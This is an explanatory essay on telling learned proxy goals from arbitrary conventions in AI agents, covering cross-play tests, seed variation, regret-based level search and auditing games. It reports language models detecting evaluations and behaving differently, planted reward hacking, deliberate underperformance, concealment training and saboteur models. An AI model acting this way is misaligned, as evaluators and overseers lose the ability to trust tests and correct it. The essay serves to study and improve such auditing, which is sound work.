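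| Extra phrase | The nurse by the pilot saw the clerks. / The clerks saw the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive | The pilot was called by the nurse. / The pilot called the nurse. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Clause after the verb | The nurse heard the pilot left. / The nurse heard the pilot. | 0% | 5% | 2% |

On sentences with swapped subjects and objects, some models scored somewhat above the 50 percent expected from guessing, while others got every question wrong. On passive sentences, all 100 models failed almost completely. The same set of models therefore shows both a solution that varies by chance between runs and a shortcut that every run learned. Comparing the runs would have raised suspicion about the swapped sentences but not the passive ones, where nearly all the answers agreed but were wrong.

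*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. On the sentences where results varied most, the models formed two groups, one that used syntax and one that mostly matched words. The groups occupied separate basins of the training loss, so roughly speaking, a model can't change gradually from one solution to the other without first getting worse at the training task. The two groups are similar in this way to robots that swerve left and robots that swerve right.

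McCoy and colleagues think the variation arises because training favours many solutions equally, so small accidents determine which one a run reaches. They suggest that models with stronger inductive biases would vary less. A stronger bias would improve the runs, however, only if it favoured the intended solution. The study may understate the variation, since all 100 runs started from the same copy of BERT.

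### A preference that looked like a shared bias

Learned goals also show both patterns, and it can be hard to tell which one applies. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time, as if it had learned to seek a colour instead of a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt this experiment in a simpler maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In a first set of 100 agents that differed only in seed, most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents chose it while others still chose the gem.

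The agents' apparent preference for colour over shape came largely from an arbitrary choice between colour channels. An agent receives an image as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red and a green line, the agents split about evenly between the two, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

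In the original maze, most runs had made the same choice, probably because the background textures made one grid more useful than the other. So a proxy can be as arbitrary as the choice of a lever and still appear in most runs if some detail of the environment favors it. Shared tie-breaking likewise leads most runs to the same convention.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare results by training 512 agents to reach a white line and testing each with 11 pairs of other objects. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and it was as skilful as the others. If a behaviour occurs once in 512 runs, ten runs have about a 2 percent chance of including it, so comparing a handful of runs will probably miss it. Good results from other runs are therefore weak evidence about whether the one a developer releases is an outlier.

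### Newer language models

More recent studies of language models also find both agreement between training runs and differences due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training followed much the same course whatever the seed, apart from a few outlier runs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained from different seeds disagree when predicting the next token. The predictions became more alike early in training, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. This recovery was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. If the trend with size continues, separate runs of today's much larger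 models may agree more closely, in their faults as well as their strengths. But proxy goals matter most in unusual situations, and the result for rare words suggests that runs may agree less there.

Neither study measured goals. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) comes a little closer, since it looks at whether models do what their training was meant to teach. It reports on a 35-billion-parameter model that went through the same additional training three times, each time with a different seed. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent across seeds.

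### Why variation alone does not expose a proxy

These studies weaken the claim that conventions vary between runs while proxies recur, since both conventions and proxies can vary or recur. A more important difference is that runs that learn different proxies can still perform alike on ordinary tests. The BERT models varied greatly in how they handled syntax, yet their scores on ordinary questions were within 1.2 points of one another. The maze agents could all reach a yellow line, whichever grid they used to find it. The differences appeared only when the researchers introduced unusual sentences or new objects.

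Cross-play can expose incompatible conventions because the mismatch itself lowers the score. If two robots meet head-on and one swerves to its left while the other swerves to its right, they crash. But two warehouse agents with different proxy goals, one heading for the leftmost shelf and the other for the red label, would not get in each other's way in the usual layout, so they would score well in cross-play.

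### Wrong about the partner or wrong about the goal

An agent with an overfitted convention can have exactly the right goal. Treutlein and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as a problem of choosing between policies that are all optimal for the same reward. For example, two robots that learned different conventions can swerve into each other even though both are trying to avoid a crash and each would have succeeded with its usual partner.

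Language models sometimes write down enough of their reasoning to show this. In the failed cat and dog game that Hayler and colleagues recorded, Gemini 3 Pro weighed a guaranteed 5 points against a possible 10 and decided that a rational partner would try for the 10. GPT-5.2 then guessed "dog" to win the team those 10 points. As far as their written reasoning shows, both models were pursuing the shared reward and were wrong only about each other.

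Simply telling the agents what the light means would fix such errors, but telling the leftmost-shelf agent how its partner behaves would not change where it takes the goods.

Greater skill also affects the two failures differently. An agent that is better at working out what its partner is doing should clash less, although Hayler and colleagues found no steady improvement of this kind among newer language models. An agent with a wrong goal can use extra skill to pursue that goal more effectively. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill because a capable agent can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. A clash of conventions is closer to an accident, so experience with conventions may make us too hopeful about what happens to proxy goals as systems become more capable.

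The line between the two errors is not always sharp. By the behavioural definition that Shah and colleagues use, an agent that always pulls lever 5 could have "pull lever 5" as its goal, with matching its partner as a side effect. The lever game has only one move, so the agent's behaviour in it cannot show which goal it has. In a repeated game, an agent whose goal is to match should switch to lever 2 after seeing its partner pull that lever several times. But an agent with that goal might fail to switch because it never learned to adapt, as with the Hanabi agents that needed thousands of further games to adjust to a new partner. The agent that kept following a wrong companion is a similar borderline case.

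### What the score registers

A clash of conventions lowers the team's reward during the test, so the tester doesn't need to know what the convention was, or even suspect that there was one. This makes cross-play an unusually convenient test for conventions, but there is no similarly convenient test for proxy goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested policies in mazes where a mouse could learn to seek a location instead of the cheese. On levels where both goals require the same behaviour, policies from every training method scored highly, including those that failed on other levels. To find out what the failing policies were doing, the researchers had to define a separate reward for the proxy goal, which they had not used in training, and score the policies on that too. The results suggest that the policies were still skilful enough to pursue the proxy on the levels where they missed the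 cheese. A tester can score policies this way only after guessing what the proxy might be.

A drop in the cross-play score does not identify the convention behind it, so Fukushima and Puphal looked for conventions in Hanabi another way. For each played card, they calculated the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, and compared this with how often plays actually failed. Among agents at the fifth level of Off-Belief Learning, plays failed 21.68 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. Among people on an online Hanabi platform, the difference was 26.16 points, even though the people scored lower on average. Both groups were evidently reading more into the hints than their literal content.

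Fukushima and Puphal also tried to break the agents' conventions by forbidding them to play a card in certain situations where they relied heavily on such readings. Blocking plays in one kind of situation lowered the score little more than blocking plays at random equally often, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several kinds together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each kind separately added up to only 0.77. A test that breaks one correlation can thus miss a convention that has a substitute, and the same could happen with a proxy. Suppose the order shelf in the warehouse is always on the left and always has a lamp above it, and the agent has learned to use both cues. If the tester moves the shelf and the lamp together, the agent may still find the shelf without having learned anything about the red label.

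Conventions that all runs share are a better model of proxy goals than the clashes that cross-play was designed to find. Like proxy goals, these shared conventions don't hurt performance until the tester changes something the partners have in common.

### Models that recognize a test

A small network trained to play Hanabi receives the same kind of input in a test as in training, and ordinary training does not reward it for behaving differently in the two. The sabotaging agents in Cui and colleagues' study did behave differently with unfamiliar partners, but only because their training had rewarded them for it.

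Current language models can often tell that a situation looks artificial. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that one model the institute tested before release considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Some cross-play tests make it obvious that they are tests, including that of Hayler and colleagues, whose prompts explained the scoring. This is a fair way to measure how well models can coordinate when they try, but it does not show what they would do in ordinary work with the same partners.

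OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a model may change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the evaluator wants, so a test can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of six models in a safety test of whether models respect warnings and in similar real work with Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned in their reasoning that someone was testing them in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

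All six models behaved worse when they suspected a test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, though one might expect them to behave better. Their behavior depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They respected the warning 61 percent of the time when they guessed the purpose correctly, but only 23 percent when they thought it was testing whether they could resist malicious instructions hidden in their material. The match between test cases and real ones was approximate, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test results also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them.

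Little is known about how strongly this awareness affects other tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that Anthropic takes from its models' internal states. In 43 percent of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

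These studies were not about coordination, so they don't show how much awareness of being tested distorts cross-play scores. But they do show that small game agents can teach us only so much about language models. A Hanabi agent that passes a cross-play test has at least shown how it usually behaves with those partners, whereas a language model with a proxy goal might work out what the test is for and behave as the designers intend until it is over.

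### The weight of a pass

A failed cross-play test is a useful warning even before anyone has found the cause, because it shows that training did not prepare the agent for some reasonable partners and gives the developer games to examine. A pass is weaker evidence. Hayler and colleagues call good results in their games necessary but not sufficient for coordination in the real world, and a pass may be even weaker evidence that an agent has not learned a proxy goal. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an agent with the wrong goal was to fail the test.

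Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

P(proxy | pass) = P(proxy) × P(pass | proxy) / [ P(proxy) × P(pass | proxy) + P(intended) × P(pass | intended) ]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an agent pursues a proxy goal and an 80 percent chance that it pursues the intended one. An agent with the intended goal passes the test 90 percent of the time. The partners in the pool seldom disturb the proxy, so an agent that pursues it passes 85 percent of the time. After a pass, the probability of a proxy goal is

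0.20 × 0.85 / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.17 / 0.89 ≈ 0.19.

The pass has lowered the developer's estimate by about one percentage point.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other faults. Each row starts from a 20 percent chance that the agent has that fault and an 80 percent chance that it has none.

| Suspected fault | Chance that a faulty agent passes | Probability of the fault after a pass | Probability of the fault after a failure |
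|---|---|---|---|
| Convention that clashes with the test partners' | 5% | 1% | 70% |
| Proxy goal that the partners seldom disturb | 85% | 19% | 27% |
| Goal of following the partner, with wrong guides in the pool | 10% | 3% | 69% |

Passing cross-play can thus be strong evidence against one fault and almost none against another. Cross-play is a good test for clashing conventions because agents with such conventions usually fail it. It can test for a proxy goal just as well, as the last row shows, but only if the tester has thought of that goal and chosen partners that expose it.

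The 20 percent in these examples is a guess, and in practice developers have little to base it on. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict its behavior. It covers agents from more than 100 pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Reliable predictions would give the calculation a better starting point.

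If half of the agents whose goal is to follow their partner recognize the test and behave as intended while it lasts, the chance that an agent with this goal passes rises from 10 to 50 percent. The probability that an agent that passes has the fault then rises from 3 to 12 percent.

Testing with more partners gives only limited evidence against a proxy goal. Suppose the 20 percent chance of a proxy goal consists of a 4 percent chance of one about the partner and a 16 percent chance of one about the environment. An agent with the first kind passes with any given partner 65 percent of the time. An agent with the second kind passes 90 percent of the time, as does an agent with the intended goal. One pass again lowers the probability of a proxy goal to 19 percent, and five independent passes lower it to 17.3 percent. After 20 passes it is 16.7 percent, and it stays there with further passes because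 they cannot distinguish the environment proxy from the intended goal.

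## Which additional tests can tell the intended goal from a proxy?

Once testing with more partners no longer lowers the probability that an agent has learned a proxy goal, a tester has to change something else. Changing labels or starting situations takes little work, and building new environments takes more. Looking inside an agent requires access that outside testers often lack.

### Shuffling the labels

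A relabelling test checks whether two agents rely on names or numbers that they happen to share. The tester draws a random relabelling φ of the task for one of them, translates its observations and actions to match, and computes

label dependence = J(π₁, π₂) − the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Other-Play maximizes the second term during training. Measuring label dependence requires no extra training runs, because it can be done on a single pair that learned together. In the lever game, an agent that picks the first of the nine best levers in its list has a label dependence of 1 − 0.11 = 0.89, while an Other-Play agent has a label dependence of 0.

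Hayler and colleagues built this kind of shuffling into some of their games for language models. In one, the first player knows which of two levers is correct and can send a square or a circle to the second player, who picks a lever. They play ten rounds, worth up to 10 points each. In a harder version, the first player presses a button marked "apple" or "banana", and a hidden random link, fixed for the whole game, determines which shape the second player sees. A code based on the order of the names is useless in the first round, but the players can still build a code from the results of earlier rounds. Players who start without a code can expect about 90 points, because a blind first guess scores zero on average.

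Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 without the shuffling and 82.0 with it. The first score suggests that the copies often agreed on a code before they had any evidence for it. GPT-5.2's score fell only from 82.7 to 77.0, a drop that could be due to chance over 50 games.

Relabelling does not affect conventions that don't depend on labels. In the two-lever game, two agents that both switch after a match still score 0.5 however the tester numbers the levers. The relabelling must also preserve the task, as it does in the label-free game of Treutlein and colleagues. In Hanabi, colours can be relabelled this way but ranks cannot, so the test cannot reveal a shared preference for rank hints.

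Mirroring the agent's view and controls could expose the leftmost-shelf agent in the warehouse, because the order shelf would then be on the right. But an agent that had never seen a mirrored warehouse might fail this test just because it got lost. Shuffling the partner's labels reveals little about the agent's goal, since the leftmost-shelf agent would deliver to the same place whatever its partner called the shelves.

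### Hand-written edge cases

Programmers often check software with unit tests, each of which sets up one situation and specifies the correct result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to Overcooked, using situations where the right action would be obvious to a person. If a finished soup is standing on a counter, the agent should deliver it. If the agent is blocking a partner who insists on delivering a soup, it should move aside. If the partner has stopped moving, the agent should take over the partner's work.

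The tests fell into three groups. In the first, the correct response was roughly the same for any partner, so a failure suggested that the agent handled the state of the kitchen poorly. In the second, the correct response depended on what the partner was doing, and in the third, the agent also had to remember the partner's earlier behaviour. Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times, varying the positions of cooks and objects, and recorded the agent's success rate. To check that the tests were reasonable, they also ran a hand-built planning program, which scored 86, 95 and 75 percent on the three groups, respectively.

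They compared these results with the average reward that each agent earned with 20 held-out partners, ten that imitated people and ten planning programs with different habits. The two measures often did not match. Agents generally did better on the tests when their training episodes began from varied states, taken from recorded games between people. But their average reward stayed level if they had trained with imitators of people, and fell if they had trained with planning programs. A developer who looked only at the reward would have seen no reason to keep the change.

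The reward also depended on the choice of test partners. Agents that trained with a mixture of imitators and planners did about as well on the tests as agents that trained with imitators alone, but earned a clearly higher reward. Knott and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the test partners, which were also a mixture of imitators and planners.

No trained agent passed more than 65 percent of the tests, but those agents date from 2021, so the result doesn't show how today's agents would do. In later Overcooked experiments by Gessler and colleagues, varied starting states raised cross-play scores, so the trade-off between test performance and reward isn't universal.

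Hayler and colleagues (2026) use nine small games for language models, each isolating one coordination problem, and count failures as well as average scores. In their miniature Hanabi, a safe plan always earns 8 and a risky plan earns 10 in 80 percent of games and 0 in the rest, so both average 8.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In another of the games, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Each turn costs 1 point and a collapse costs 1,000. Hayler and colleagues had two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast play 50 games, with and without their short instructions to avoid arbitrary signals and roles.

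| | Average score | Games that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Without instructions | −149.7 | 14% |
| With instructions | −15.9 | 30% |

A game counted as a failure if it scored −20 or less. With the instructions, the players sometimes got stuck on land, each waiting for the other to go first. They failed more often, but the failures did far less damage. The increase in failures is uncertain with 50 games.

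Hand-written tests have an advantage when the scoring rule itself may be wrong, because the person writing the test decides what counts as success. The leftmost-shelf agent would fail a test that checks whether goods reached the red-labelled shelf, even if the warehouse's sensor gave it full points. But these tests take human effort to write and cover only what somebody thought of. Knott and colleagues added cases after watching and playing with trained agents, and they warn that even a perfect score would not show that an agent is robust. They also left out the relatively few situations in which the correct response was unclear.

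### Changing partner and environment together

In a crossed design, the tester pairs the agent with every partner in every environment. With familiar and new versions of each, this gives the four conditions of the warehouse example. If S is the team's score, the design also measures an interaction:

[S(new partner, new place) − S(familiar partner, new place)] − [S(new partner, usual place) − S(familiar partner, usual place)]

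The interaction is zero when a new partner has the same effect in both places. It was zero for all three warehouse agents, so one test with a new partner and another with a moved shelf would have been enough to tell them apart.

Some faults appear only when the partner and the shelf's location both change, so a tester who changes one at a time will miss them. Suppose a fourth agent follows its usual partner to the order shelf but goes to the leftmost shelf if it does not recognize its partner. With its usual partner, it scores 10 wherever the order shelf is, because the partner leads it there. With a new partner, it scores 10 when the order shelf is in its usual place on the far left, and 0 when the shelf has moved. The interaction between the two changes is (0 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −10.

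Jha and colleagues tested agents with new partners and new environments together in Overcooked. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents in self-play across kitchens it generated, which they call cross-environment cooperation. Other agents trained in a single kitchen using ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, which adds randomness to the training partner's actions and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do. Every method trained for 3 billion steps. The researchers then measured cross-play in the five standard kitchens and in 100 newly generated ones.

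The Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored 0 in all 100 new kitchens. The agents trained across kitchens coped with the new ones and also had higher average cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens, which their training had excluded. Further training in a single standard kitchen raised their scores there but lowered them in the new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues recognized that their cross-play scores might be high only because every run had learned the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Such agents could do well with each other but be unable to work with a stranger. The researchers therefore also paired agents trained by different methods, and the agents trained across kitchens still did well.

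As a further check, Jha and colleagues had 80 people play with their agents, which had trained across kitchens. In two standard kitchens, people scored higher with these agents than with Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than with E3T agents, which had trained in those two kitchens. People still rated the agents trained across kitchens as better partners than the E3T agents, and collided with them less often. The researchers suggest that an agent that adapts to people may lose points when those people play badly.

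The agents trained in a single kitchen probably scored 0 in new kitchens because their skills did not transfer, not because they had learned the wrong goal. Jha and colleagues think these agents had memorized sequences of movements, such as going to the third cell from the left.

Even a huge number of environments may include none that separates two goals, as with CoinRun's 100,000 training levels. A proxy could still rely on anything that stays the same in all 10¹⁷ kitchens. Testing every combination is also impractical with human partners, because 20 partners in 100 kitchens make 2,000 pairings. A fast simulator can manage that many, but Jha and colleagues used only two kitchens for their study with people.

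### Building levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for environments that can separate the true goal from a proxy, instead of testing on many environments. They call a level distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores, on the true goal, more than a chosen amount C below the best possible score. A level can therefore count as distinguishing even if a particular proxy-seeking agent does well on it.

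Researchers built three maze games in which a mouse could learn a proxy instead of the true goal. They varied how many training levels distinguished the two, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, the mouse learned the true goal only when that share was surprisingly large.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
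|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The alternative they studied chooses training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the current policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

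Here θ is the level and V is the expected reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training keeps returning to those levels until the mouse learns to find the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst regret over all levels is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score in use will be within ε of the best for any mixture of those levels.

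Real training methods only approximate this. The simpler of the two in the study stores high-regret levels and returns to them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. When 1 percent of levels were distinguishing levels, both methods prevented the corner proxy, but ordinary training did not. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best score for each maze, it prevented the proxy at every share above zero, even 1 in 100,000.

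When the method didn't know the best possible score, it could do worse than ordinary training. In keys and chests, it had to estimate that score from the agent's best result so far. Test levels had few chests, so agents seldom did well on them by chance. The estimates for these important levels were therefore too low, and the method overlooked them.

A tester could run the same search against a finished agent. The tester would not have to guess the proxy, because high regret shows that the agent is missing something, whatever the reason. The search also avoids a problem that Knott and colleagues raise about looking for the partner with which an agent scores worst: that partner could just block the serving counter. No agent can score above 0 with such a partner, so regret is also 0 and the search would not select it. ZSC-Eval similarly divides an agent's score by what the best response to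 each partner would earn.

The search still depends on a generator able to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. ACCEL failed to prevent the proxy when the training mixture contained no such levels and its edits could not create any, but it succeeded when its edits could. The search also assumes a reliable reward, and nobody can simply calculate the best possible score in a game as complicated as Hanabi, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did for mazes.

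Testing on one level that separates the intended goal from the proxy may not be enough. The researchers tested individual mice in 122 mazes that had the same walls and starting point but different cheese locations. Some mice found the cheese in part of the maze and missed it elsewhere. These mice would have passed a single test if the cheese had been in a spot where they could find it.

### Looking inside the agent

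If the intended goal and the proxy lead to the same behaviour in every available situation, behavioural tests cannot tell them apart. A tester may still learn something from the agent's training data or internal activity. Researchers have tried this mostly on language models, using auditing games. One team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. Because the behaviour is known to the first team, the auditors' findings can be checked against it.

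*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given the hidden objective of reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found this objective. It also mentions another auditing game, in which auditors who could only interact with the models from outside failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

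People cannot play such a game again once they know the answer, so later studies used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the game designed by Marks and colleagues in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and a way to search its training data were key to success. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may be too favourable.

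Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing more broadly. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could do besides chat | Success |
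|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have another model write varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Have the target write the user's messages, from varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Have the target continue varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Push the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools work without access to the model's internal activity, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window gives. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

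One planted behaviour resembles a fault that only certain partners can expose. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor that could only chat with the model rarely found this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model wrote users who said they were from Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Examining how a model predicts its users will behave can therefore suggest which partner to test next.

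The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the auditor found it in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, so a current one might do better.

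Examining a model's internal activity is not always worth the effort. *Pando* (2026) taught models hidden decision rules and controlled whether the models explained their decisions truthfully. When they did, asking them questions worked at least as well as any tool for examining internal activity. When explanations were missing or false, such tools could help, but only if they singled out the features the decision depended on.

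### Checking the test on planted faults

Planted faults can also be used to check other tests. A test meant to detect a proxy goal should fail an agent known to have one. Such agents are easy to create in games. Training only on levels where the cheese is in the corner produces mice that seek the corner, and training only on levels that distinguish the two goals produces mice that seek the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained both kinds for comparison. Some of the test mazes had no solution, so the cheese-seeking mice's scores also indicated how high a score to expect. In tests for conventions, Color Bot can serve as the planted fault. A partner pool that passes both Color Bot and a rank-hinting agent does not test for the difference between them.

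Such checks can replace some of the guesses in the calculation of what a pass is worth, which began with a 20 percent chance of a proxy goal. Suppose a tester trains 20 leftmost-shelf agents and finds that 17 pass cross-play but only 3 pass a test with moved shelves. If agents with the intended goal pass either test 90 percent of the time, a pass in cross-play again lowers the probability of this proxy only to 19 percent. A pass with moved shelves lowers it to

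0.20 × 0.15 / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4 percent.

The estimate from twenty agents is rough. The true pass rate with moved shelves could be as high as 38 percent, and the probability that an agent that passed had learned the proxy would then be about 10 percent.

The tester also needs agents without the fault, because a test that fails every agent would catch every planted proxy. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at Anthropic that included such a check. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result does not extend to models that conceal their aims.

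Planting a fault in a model can change more than the tester intended. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the models released with *Pando*. On average, they kept 86 percent of the original model's score for chat quality, and their reasoning had become easy to tell from the original's. One had learned to answer only yes or no, even when an auditor asked for its reasons, and an auditor could mistake that damage for concealment. Among 19 models from another collection, a common tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76), so testing a useful tool on a damaged model can make it look useless.

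Planted behaviours can also make a test look more effective than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave clear traces inside it, making the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise describes it as unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours help as much with natural ones. Planting the same fault in several ways gives at least some idea of how much a test's success depends on the planting method.
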